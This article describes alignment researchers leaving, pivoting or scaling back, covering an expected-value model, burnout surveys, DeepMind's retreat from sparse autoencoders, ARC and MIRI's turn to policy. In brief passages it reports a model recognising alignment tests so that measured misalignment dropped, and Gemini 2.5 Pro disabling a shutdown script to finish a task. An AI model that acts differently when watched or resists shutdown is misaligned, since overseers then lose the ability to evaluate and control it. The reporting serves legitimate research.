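# Disillusionment with alignment research progress as a reason for leaving

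## How a belief about research becomes a reason to leave

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers work in AI companies, government institutes, universities and non-profits, and many took up the work because they thought failure could be catastrophic, even causing human extinction. Some have since left or cut back because they changed their minds about the research. They may have concluded that their own approach had failed, that the whole field was stuck, that competition between AI companies would make any result useless, or that ordinary engineering would solve the problem without them. They disagree about many things, including how dangerous AI is.

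Alignment researchers mostly work within agendas, which are lines of work based on one idea of how to solve alignment or a part of it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a series of annual surveys of the field, covers many of them. One entry on the review's website describes "pragmatic interpretability", whose practitioners study the inside of an AI model with lightweight tools: probes, which detect what the model represents, and steering, which pushes its internal state in a chosen direction. The entry's "theory of change", its account of how the work should lead to safer AI, is that applying such tools to concrete problems will soon give developers ways to detect hidden goals in a model. A theory of change is a chain of claims about the world, and a researcher can stop believing any of them.

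The decision to leave also depends heavily on timelines, the estimates of when AI will match or exceed humans at most intellectual work. Someone who expects such systems in five years will see little value in a research agenda that needs fifteen.

Disillusionment here means lowering one's expectations of what one's research will achieve. Even a cheerful, well-rested person can be disillusioned in this sense. Disillusioned researchers may leave alignment research altogether (exit), change their agenda or type of work while pursuing the same goal (pivot), or stay with less effort or fewer staff (scale back). Some carry on exactly as before.

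### Burnout, lost trust and lost funding

From outside, burnout can look the same as disillusionment. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines burnout as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress, with three dimensions: exhaustion, mental distance from one's job or cynicism about it, and reduced professional efficacy. A researcher who has grown cynical about the job and gets less done will probably speak badly of the research too. But rest or a better manager may cure burnout without providing any evidence about whether the research agenda works.

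Demoralization is the loss of hope and of the sense that one's efforts matter. It may follow from a sober reading of bad results, or occur without any new results. Loss of trust in an employer is different because it is a judgment about an organisation. Someone who thinks a company ignores its safety staff can pursue the same research agenda at another company with as much confidence in it as before.

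A researcher can leave the field for lack of money without changing any belief about the research. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), a programmer who posts as rmoehn describes such a case. He had spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher from Kagoshima, in southern Japan. Paul Christiano, an established alignment researcher, paid for nine months of his work between January 2019 and January 2020. Then two grant-makers, the EA Foundation Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, turned him down. He knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him remotely, and he could not move to a research hub for family reasons. His highest degree was a bachelor's in computer science, and months of self-study did not make up for what he lacked in mathematics, machine learning and research method. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams carry out research projects, admitted him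 to its 2020 round in Toronto and chose his proposal for one of the teams, but he could not find the money to live on during the programme.

He mentioned doubt about the research once in his post, near the end. He wrote that he knew when his software worked, but research always left him unsure whether he was doing anything useful, and he thought more feedback could have fixed this. The post's full title continues "you better stay", and he told readers not to abandon the field. By October 2020 he was coordinating applications for a later AI Safety Camp.

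Money and skills do not fully explain why he left. He wrote that he could have gone back to part-time paid work, filled the gaps and tried again, but that he did not feel like it after four years of doing what he thought he should.

### The value of staying

A changed belief gives someone a reason to leave only if it changes the value of staying: the expected good that a researcher does by continuing, compared with the best alternative use of their time. One can estimate the good done by continuing as a product of four factors:

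- *need*, the chance that the problem remains unsolved without further work;
- *success*, the chance that this line of work solves it in time;
- *uptake*, the chance that developers use the result;
- *share*, the fraction of the progress that is due to this one person.

With invented values of 0.5 for need, 0.1 for success, 0.5 for uptake and 0.001 for share, the researcher's own contribution to the chance of averting a failure is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.000025, or one in 40,000. That is small, but if the failure would kill eight billion people, it amounts to 200,000 lives saved in expectation.

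Two colleagues could both start from these numbers and then change their minds. One becomes a pessimist and lowers the estimate of success from 0.1 to 0.01. The other becomes an optimist who thinks current methods will probably suffice, and lowers the estimate of need from 0.5 to 0.05.

| | Need | Success | Uptake | Share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting view | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.000025 |
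| Pessimist | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0000025 |
| Optimist | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0000025 |

Suppose each of them could do 0.00001 worth of good, on the same scale, in another job. Both should stay before the change and leave after it. They could resign in the same week, one because alignment looks hopeless and the other because it looks nearly done, and an observer who saw only the resignations could not tell who had which reason.

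Pessimists who doubt their research will succeed may well go somewhere different from optimists who think it is less needed. The chance of success varies between agendas, so a pessimist about one can move to another that looks more promising. An optimist who lowers their estimate of the need for alignment research sees less value in every agenda, and so has more reason to look outside the field.

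Real revisions can be nearly as large as the invented ones. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. It also reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. According to the same article, Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks that safe and aligned AI is possible but that companies will not produce it without regulation, so in the model's terms he doubts uptake more than success.

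The model also explains rmoehn's advice. He had reason to think his share was small, and he had no one to pay him. Neither problem is evidence to other researchers about need, success or uptake, so he could leave and urge others to stay without contradicting himself. Someone who leaves because they now think success is very unlikely across the whole field would find it harder to give that advice, since their reason for leaving applies to every colleague.

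A low estimate of success is not by itself a reason to leave. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and found that they generally did not believe current research was on track to solve alignment, yet they were still working on it. Staying makes sense if they thought the need was great and their alternatives were poor. The most pessimistic researchers may also have already left, in which case a survey of current researchers would have missed them.

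*How much does work in AI safety help the world* introduced an interactive calculator for this kind of estimate, built on a method from a researcher named Owen. Users entered the total existential risk from advanced AI, the proportion of bad outcomes that doubling the safety effort would avert, and the eventual size of the research community. A commenter objected that early work counts for more per person than a head-count suggests. *The impact you might have working on AI safety* compares the probability of doom with and without one's work, using different inputs that include timelines for AI and for alignment, how AI would turn out by default, and how much one helps one's organisation. The interactive calculator's makers expected its answers to be right only to within a few orders of magnitude. A tenfold cut is one order of magnitude, so the changes that lead both colleagues to leave in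 the example are smaller than the likely error in the estimate. The final figure is therefore too imprecise to justify resigning, and the breakdown is more useful for finding out which belief has changed.

The four factors are also not independent. If new experiments show that alignment is harder than people thought, success falls, but need rises because ordinary methods are less likely to be enough. If success drops from 0.1 to 0.02 while need rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the product is 0.000009, nearly twice the 0.000005 that results from changing success alone. Shorter timelines may lower both success and uptake, because researchers have less time to finish and hurried developers are probably less willing to adopt a costly result. The multiplication is exact only if each chance is conditional on what comes before it. Success is then the chance that the work succeeds given that the problem would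 otherwise stay open, and uptake is the chance that developers use the result given that the work has succeeded.

People also leave because their alternatives have improved, such as when a policy job opens up or they get the chance to found an organisation. If the other job in the example comes to be worth 0.00003 instead of 0.00001, the researcher should take it even if their beliefs about alignment research haven't changed. Others may wrongly see the departure as a judgment on the research.

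The product cannot represent the possibility that alignment research does harm, because none of its factors can be negative. The research might do harm, for instance, by making AI systems easier to sell and so speeding up their development. Anyone who comes to believe this of their own work has a reason to stop even if they have nothing better to do.

### What is known about motives

Most of the evidence on why people leave is in their own words. Individuals write farewell posts, and organisations publish strategy statements, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did when it turned from technical research to policy and communication. These documents give the reasoning in detail, which no survey does, but they are public statements by people who may want to keep their friends and find another job, and who may not know their own motives very well. Two weeks after his post, rmoehn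 added that his biggest strategic mistake had probably been to chase results and jobs from the start instead of spending 2016 to 2018 on the basics of machine learning. In December he changed his explanation again, writing that projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area. A single farewell post is therefore weak evidence about causes, since even a careful and honest writer revised his explanation twice in nine months.

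Interviews can reveal opinions that nobody has published. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 experts, held because many ideas in the field exist "only in people’s heads and in lunchtime conversations". But the interviews were about the strategic situation of AI safety, and 17 people are too few to show how common a view is.

The survey figure closest to this subject measures how many people had considered cutting back or leaving because of psychological challenges. Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, described the survey in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez (2026), published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. His team surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes, and between 60 and 110 answered, depending on the question. Of these, 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving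 because of such challenges, and 59% had some experience of burnout. The 45% figure does not show how many had lost faith in their research, or how many actually left. Julian Hazell, who discussed the results in *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, pointed out that the respondents had selected themselves. A commenter there compared the 45% with a figure of 51% from early-career academia, for people who had considered leaving over work-related mental health. On that comparison, thoughts of leaving may owe as much to ordinary academic-style working conditions as to anything specific to AI.

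Records of who stays in the field are also incomplete. Another commenter on Hazell's post looked for a census of the workforce that separated stable jobs from temporary ones and found none. The commenter said that MATS, a large fellowship programme that trains alignment researchers, reports that about 80% of its alumni remain in AI safety, but argued that many of them are moving between short fellowships and grants. If so, some people who seem to have left because they lost faith in the research may have left because their contracts ended. The 123 respondents to a 2025 MATS alumni survey were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, according to an analysis of the survey. People who left in disappointment had little reason to fill it in. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which draws on the profiles of more than 600 former fellows, lists as an open question how many still work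 in the field one, two or three years later.

Many people leave without publicly explaining why. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a post of August 2026, notes that organisers can easily count applications, placements and new organisations, but that what happens to people later is "harder to see". It describes an unnamed participant in a summer residency who arrived well connected and nearly certain of making a career in AI safety, burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional path and dropped some of the safety work they had already been doing. The post also mentions bad management and a move that does not suit a partner, and people who leave for such reasons rarely write essays about it.

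A public departure can suggest disillusionment where there is none. Geoffrey Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving the UK's AI Security Institute for family reasons and would start a new non-profit for alignment research. Someone tallying resignations would count him as a loss, though he was neither disillusioned nor leaving the field.

Nobody appears to have published figures on how many people leave alignment research for each reason. The documented cases come disproportionately from people who had an argument to make and an audience for it, so they probably overstate how often people leave because their beliefs about the research changed.

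## Giving up a failed agenda without leaving the field

Researchers who lose faith in their own agenda may still believe in someone else's. This depends partly on whether the findings that changed their minds count against only their own method or against every method like it.

### What counts against an agenda

A counterexample or an impossibility argument can immediately end an agenda that rests on a claim about every case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, assumes that every surprising regularity in a computation has an explanation, so a single regularity that provably had none would refute the assumption. Few agendas depend on such a strong claim. If a method's advocates say only that it usually helps, they can use a counterexample to learn where it fails and continue their work.

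An agenda can also lose to a simple baseline, meaning an established method that does the same job with less effort. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, gives an example from an "auditing game", in which teams looked for a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model. Interpretability tools had seemed the best way to find it, but searching the training data by meaning also worked well. Marks took this as a reason to think that people needed interpretability as a whole less than he had believed.

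Some methods do well on their developers' measure but fail at the practical task. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, describes a hypothetical lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". The detector would get a top score on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceived people strategically.

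Progress may also be real but too slow. The Google DeepMind team behind that post wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It particularly values work that would pay off in two to five, in case artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, arrives that soon. The team sees some progress on networks that are interpretable by design, but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough to use on the most capable models. That objection would be weaker if AGI were further away.

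Finally, new AI systems may break an assumption that used to hold. Alignment tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers altered the model's internal state to weaken that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

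Apart from a proof, none of these findings is conclusive alone, and researchers who give up an agenda have usually met several of them.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings. A language model turns each word or piece of a word in its input into a long list of numbers, called an activation. A single number in the list rarely stands for anything a person could name. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model stores more concepts than the list has numbers, so the concepts overlap.

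A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to untangle them. Its encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder then rebuilds x from that list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_W d_W

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction the SAE has learned, fᵢ measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises non-zero entries, so the SAE has to describe each activation with a few directions out of thousands. Researchers call the entries of f latents and infer what each one might mean from the text that makes it fire. For instance, one latent in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model responds to mentions of living rooms.

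If latents matched the concepts a model actually uses, a reader could list all the concepts it was using at a given moment and check the list for deception. Marks calls this hope "enumerative safety" and thinks it is why many people were excited about SAEs. The method spread quickly after two 2023 papers showed promising results. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 trying to scale SAEs to larger models and studying their basic properties, and published a large collection called Gemma Scope.

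Nobody knows the true list of concepts inside a language model, so researchers mostly judged an SAE by how accurately it rebuilt activations for a given number of active latents. *EIS XIII* (2024), a critical review of Anthropic's work on SAEs, argued that the published successes were selected illustrations and did not yet show that SAEs could compete with other tools for diagnosing and debugging models.

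In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the Google DeepMind team published a test of this kind. They reasoned that if SAEs would one day support ambitious uses, they should already let people do something new. The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's request, even when the user had added a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's safety training.

The team compared SAE probes with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high. An SAE probe does the same with a small number of latents. They expected SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental features of its training data.

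The training set had 4,046 prompts and included four jailbreaks. It also had harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with two jailbreaks that the researchers had kept out of training and new harmless prompts that looked harmful. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0.

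The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training prompts and new prompts of the same kind, and 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training prompts. An SAE probe with about 20 latents fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

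The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. These probes lost less than 0.001 on the training prompts but 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after the extra training on chat data. The SAEs were therefore discarding information that mattered for the task.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such differences before comparing SAEs with the linear probe. This probably helped the probe too, since it might otherwise have relied on them, so the test was slightly unfair to SAEs.

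A single task might have suited SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on test data, once with only five standard methods to choose from and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also brought no average improvement when the researchers used as few as two training examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or corrupted up to half the labels. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary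 logistic regression.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers' own account of that study, says that promising results repeatedly fooled them and then disappeared when they looked for a strong baseline. It calls the work discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win". Researchers who hoped SAEs would succeed are less likely than critics to have rigged the comparison against them. But the two studies are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, co-wrote both.

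### Why the team changed course

Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results were disheartening but not enough on their own to make them pivot. Other groups had also reported failures when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer them. The successes that included a fair comparison mostly came from narrow or contrived settings. SAEs also had known defects, such as latents that failed to fire on some examples of the concept they seemed to represent. The team argued that compelling uses should be easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward.

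The team was less sure what had gone wrong. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help much. Or the SAEs might have missed the relevant concepts, which better training could fix. The team guessed that both explanations were partly true. It lowered the priority of SAE research, kept SAEs as a tool and said it might return to the research if someone made progress on the main defects. In the terms used earlier, it had lowered its estimate of the agenda's chance of success, but not to zero.

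By December 2025 the team had also given up the larger aim of its earlier work, which was to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, judging that even getting close was far out of reach. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda recorded that July, had reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". The team turned instead to pragmatic interpretability, the approach with lightweight tools described earlier. Its projects measure progress using a task on today's models, and they start with the methods that take the least effort, including simply asking the model or reading its written reasoning. In open-ended exploration, the team aims to drop a direction if it isn't working after two weeks.

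Google DeepMind presented the change partly as a correction of its own mistakes. The team said that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, one of the 2023 papers that set off the interest, it had learned little about whether SAEs would work. It had improved the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy without knowing what a given level of accuracy would allow anyone to do.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argued for testing methods on concrete tasks, and its main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers used steering vectors to weaken the model's recognition of tests. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better.

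The team's investigation of Google's own model Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how far they had moved from their former methods, because they never needed to examine the model's internals. In one experiment, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came before everything else, it always complied.

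In the post, the researchers asked whether they were "just giving up" and answered "Maybe?" They agreed that they had given up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on making AGI go well, which they thought was possible without it. By the definitions used here, the change was a pivot, though the team abandoned the idea that had unified the agenda.

### The case for carrying on

Marks objected to the inference from the probing tests. He argued that even an SAE that split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts might not give better probes than the ordinary kind. The tests examined whether a classifier does better when it relies on only a few concepts, and he had never seen a strong reason to expect that. He also counted linear probes as ordinary machine learning, since a user can run one without understanding anything about the model. In his view, if linear probes outperform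 SAEs, that counts against interpretability in general rather than SAEs in particular.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the experimenters had started with a human definition of harmful intent and looked for it in the model. But the model might use a slightly different concept that agrees with the human one 98% of the time. An SAE that found the model's own concept would do worse on the test, even though that concept is the one interpretability researchers want to know about. The commenter proposed having SAEs predict what the model would do next, such as whether it would refuse a request.

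Nanda replied that anyone who defends SAEs as practical tools should expect them to work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a slightly worse result, but the gap was large enough to suggest to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. The objections weaken the probing tests as evidence about what SAEs find inside a model, but they do little to defend SAEs as detectors, since a company that wants to catch harmful requests can use the cheaper probe.

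Marks attributed only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering problems that nobody had anticipated. He attributed most of the rest to cases where developers know what they want to remove from a model's thinking but cannot collect data that isolates it. His example was a classifier that relies on gender to guess people's professions from their biographies. He and his colleagues had used SAE latents to remove that reliance without any data labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words, a much simpler method, later turned out to work well on the same task. Marks said this made him less confident that the SAE method would succeed on harder cases, though he still thought the argument for trying it was sound.

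Others objected to the pragmatic approach. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that people who demand a theory of change and results within ten years will steer away from fundamental discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also criticises the plan to judge interpretability by its effect on a chosen safety measure. The *Pragmatic Vision* team conceded that undirected research might produce more of the biggest breakthroughs and wanted part of the field to pursue it. They claimed only that one more researcher would probably do more good on a pragmatic project, so some researchers still have good reason to continue their current work.

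*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* takes a similar view of SAEs. It says that researchers with a promising direction can reasonably keep working on a more ambitious version, as long as they do not confuse that with believing in the current one.

Later evidence about existing SAEs has been unfavourable. The true features of a real language model are unknown, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data built from known features. According to its abstract, three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. An SAE can therefore do fairly well on explained variance, which much of the field had been working to improve, and still miss more than nine-tenths of the features it is supposed to find. Real models may organise their concepts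 differently from artificial data, so the result does not show what share of features SAEs find in a language model.

Work on SAEs still continues. Google DeepMind announced a second Gemma Scope collection three weeks after its post on the pivot. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability.

### The return to ARC

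Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ARC's reputation for being more theoretical and abstract than other AI safety organisations. ARC also started a project to test the capabilities of AI models, which became the separate organisation METR. Christiano later became technical lead at the US government's AI Safety Institute and then at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the second half of 2026 he announced that he had returned to ARC as executive director and would spend the next six months mainly on its research agenda. He still advises the government one day a week and has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

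ARC wants to explain mechanistically why a neural network behaves as it does in training, use that explanation to predict how the network will behave in new situations, and train against any bad behaviour predicted. Christiano compares this with physics. If simulated billiard balls keep gathering on one side of a table, a physicist can eventually work out why and then calculate the effect without running the simulation. Researchers can count how many maths problems a large language model solves, but nobody can derive that number from how the model works.

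The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a network does has an explanation of this kind, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was. Gradient descent, the automatic process of small adjustments that trains a network, found the behaviour, so ARC hopes a similar automatic search could find the explanation. Christiano thinks this second assumption is less than 50% likely to be true. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

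Christiano came back anyway because he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he considers the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) approach the most promising single backup. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years could lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. Split equally among the five full-time researchers ARC lists, that reduction would be 0.08 percentage points each, about thirty times the contribution of the imaginary researcher in the earlier example. But Christiano expects ARC to grow, which would shrink each share, and his estimate may be optimistic because people who run an organisation tend to believe in it.

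Google DeepMind's team and Christiano agree that a full mechanistic understanding of today's models is far off, but they disagree about whether anyone will need it. The team thinks partial understanding and simple tools can be enough, so pursuing such a distant goal seems a poor use of effort. Christiano is planning for the case where they aren't enough. He acknowledges a strong argument against his approach, which is that AI could also take over because companies apply workable methods badly, and ARC's research would do little about that.

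ARC is now pursuing a specific technical claim, and he has said that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance this will be clear within 6 to 12 months. Researchers on an ambitious agenda rarely give an estimate like that. The short timeline makes the low odds easier to accept, because a failed attempt might take one year instead of ten.

### A smaller move

Most researchers who change direction don't announce it. One reader thanked Nanda for his post because "Most people pivot quietly". In Marks's discussion of SAEs, one researcher who had pivoted this way agreed with most of his argument and mentioned having lost confidence in interpretability more broadly. Since taking part in some early experiments, this researcher had done little mechanistic interpretability and had worked instead on "model internals and evals".

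Evals are tests of what AI systems can do and how they tend to behave. Work on model internals, as Google DeepMind uses the phrase, means using a network's activations for purposes other than understanding, such as steering the network or monitoring it for misuse. Someone who has trained probes to evaluate SAEs already knows how to do much of this, so they could drop the original goal and keep most of their skills.

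### What a pivot costs

Other researchers have to move further from their previous work. Ryan Hill and colleagues studied such moves in a 2025 *Nature* paper. They analysed 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015 and found that the impact of scientists' research dropped steeply when they changed fields, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. This "pivot penalty" appeared across fields and career stages and has grown over time.

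Hill and colleagues measured how far a paper pivoted by comparing the journals it cites with those its author had cited in recent work. They counted a paper as high-impact if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of the most distant.

These figures do not by themselves show that switching makes research worse. Scientists may switch because their work was already going badly, and newcomers may get fewer citations for equally good papers because nobody in the field knows them. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at researchers whom outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, had pushed or drawn into new areas, and found a penalty there too. That makes it more likely that switching itself harms research, though citations measure attention, not quality.

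The scientists who stayed put in Hill's data were mostly working in areas that still produced results, while an alignment researcher whose agenda has failed has to compare a weaker start in a new area with more work on something that probably won't succeed. By Hill's measure, moving from SAEs to steering vectors would also probably count as a very small pivot, since researchers in both areas read and cite much the same work.

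Short timelines can make leaving the field better than pivoting, even for someone who believes in the new agenda, because learning it takes time. For the pessimist in the earlier example, staying was worth 0.0000025 and a job outside the field 0.00001. Suppose another agenda has a 0.06 chance of success. For someone fully competent in it, working on it is worth 0.5 × 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.000015, more than the outside job. While the researcher is still learning and contributes half as much, it is worth 0.0000075, less than the outside job. If the work could matter for three more years and the researcher spends one of them learning, the average is 0.0000125, so pivoting is better. If only one year is left, the researcher spends all of it learning, and the outside job is better.

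How easily researchers can change agendas also depends a lot on their employer. Google DeepMind's team said that it had a lot of autonomy and denied that it had changed course to prove itself useful to Google. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but the team did keep its staff, computers and access to Google's models while it changed its goal. A researcher whose grant or doctoral project specifies one agenda may have to find new funding first. ARC is built around a single plan, so if its main bet fails, its researchers will have to agree on a new plan or look for other jobs.

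None of this helps someone who doesn't believe in any other agenda. Smith and colleagues had several directions they wanted to try next, including studying models deliberately trained to deceive. The researcher who had lost confidence in interpretability still thought testing AI systems was worth doing. If they had doubted that too, their skills and tolerant employer would have given them little reason to stay.

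## MIRI's move from technical research to policy and communication

The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, lost faith in their main research project in 2020. They already saw little promise in other groups' work, so they had no agenda they thought worth moving to. Their goal remained preventing an AI catastrophe, but over the next three years they gave up most of MIRI's technical alignment research and moved to campaigning for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

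MIRI had reversed course before. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI began working on making such an AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people concerned with existential risk. In 2013 it turned to agent foundations, mathematical and philosophical research on what goals, agency and reasoning are.

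### The research begun in 2017

By early 2017 MIRI's senior staff expected AGI sooner than they had a year or two earlier. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) lists several reasons, including DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. Within a few months, fairly general methods and a lot of computing power had taken Go programs from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the strongest. AI might therefore match humans at other tasks with fewer new ideas than MIRI had thought. The staff disagreed about timelines, though, and collectively they still gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI arriving after 2035.

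MIRI started some "very preliminary and exploratory" research and kept it private because publishing it might help others build AGI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe. Researchers could also concentrate better if they did not have to weigh that risk for every result.

MIRI (2020) later recalled that it had wanted the new work to provide new low-level foundations for optimisation, the process by which a system searches for good ways to reach a goal. It also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be "very transparent as cognition", and to experiment on some specific alignment problems. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, was most excited about trying to find a practical basis for alignable AI that did not depend on gradient descent. Nobody designs the reasoning of a network trained by gradient descent, whereas an AI built on the foundations Soares wanted might have been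 understandable from the start.

MIRI graded its public research each year, from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress), and compared the grades with its forecasts. Of its ten forecasts for 2015 and 2016, five were exactly right and the others were off by one to three points, some too high and some too low. For 2017, Soares forecast a 3 in decision theory, a 2 in logical uncertainty and a 1 in each of the other three areas. MIRI was grading its own work, but the grades gave outsiders something to check. Soares made no such public forecast for the private research, which became MIRI's largest focus over the next few years.

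### The verdict of December 2020

In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the new directions and disappointment with the concrete results. A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

Soares did not know why the project had failed. MIRI might have carried out the work badly, the problem might be inherently hard, or the underlying theory might be flawed. The cause matters because a better-run team could repeat a badly executed project, but nobody should build on a flawed theory. If the problem is inherently hard, other people looking for new foundations will probably get stuck too. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory, and some staff stayed to try to rescue the project. Others moved to different experiments, and some left MIRI because it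 was turning away from the work that suited them.

Soares justified moving on without knowing the cause on the grounds that alignment researchers have to finish before someone builds AGI. If a project is going slowly enough, he argued, they should drop it for one with a real chance of influencing how the first AGI systems are built. But a new project starts from nothing and has the same deadline, so the argument supports switching only if a faster project is available. In December 2020 MIRI was still looking for one. Its research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, and they did not expect their next directions to resemble those popular elsewhere.

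MIRI was not short of money. It expected to spend just over $7.4 million in 2020, more than three times its 2017 budget. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had given it $4.38 million that year, and MIRI felt it had enough support to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

Outsiders have much less evidence about MIRI's research than about sparse autoencoders, for which Google DeepMind published results that critics could dispute. MIRI's research was mostly secret, and the only published measure of its failure was how much hope two people had left. They knew the project better than anyone, so their loss of hope is some evidence that it was going badly, but outsiders can't tell whether they gave up too early or too late. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee gave a personal opinion that a research push, which the employee dated to 2020 and 2021, had been "absolutely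 the right bet" but had resulted in essentially nothing.

### Two beliefs change

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans. It kept supporting agent foundations and the 2017 research on a smaller scale, held discussions with other people working on AI risk, and wrote up views it had not previously explained in public. Its spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022. Yudkowsky's writing from this time, including his post "Death with Dignity", was extremely bleak. In late 2021 he wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI's leaders still thought it would be a mistake to give up or to comfort themselves with optimistic assumptions.

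Malo Bourgon became MIRI's chief executive in autumn 2023. On 29 November, in his *Written statement* to a US Senate forum on AI, he still described MIRI as an organisation that studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe (Bourgon, 2023). In January 2024 he announced that MIRI had changed its strategy during 2023. Its first priority was now policy, which meant getting the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Communication came second, mainly to support the policy work, and research came third.

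An agreement like that would be very hard to reach and enforce, as MIRI had always thought. For years it therefore had more hope in a technical solution, even though the field had made so little progress. Bourgon said two things had changed.

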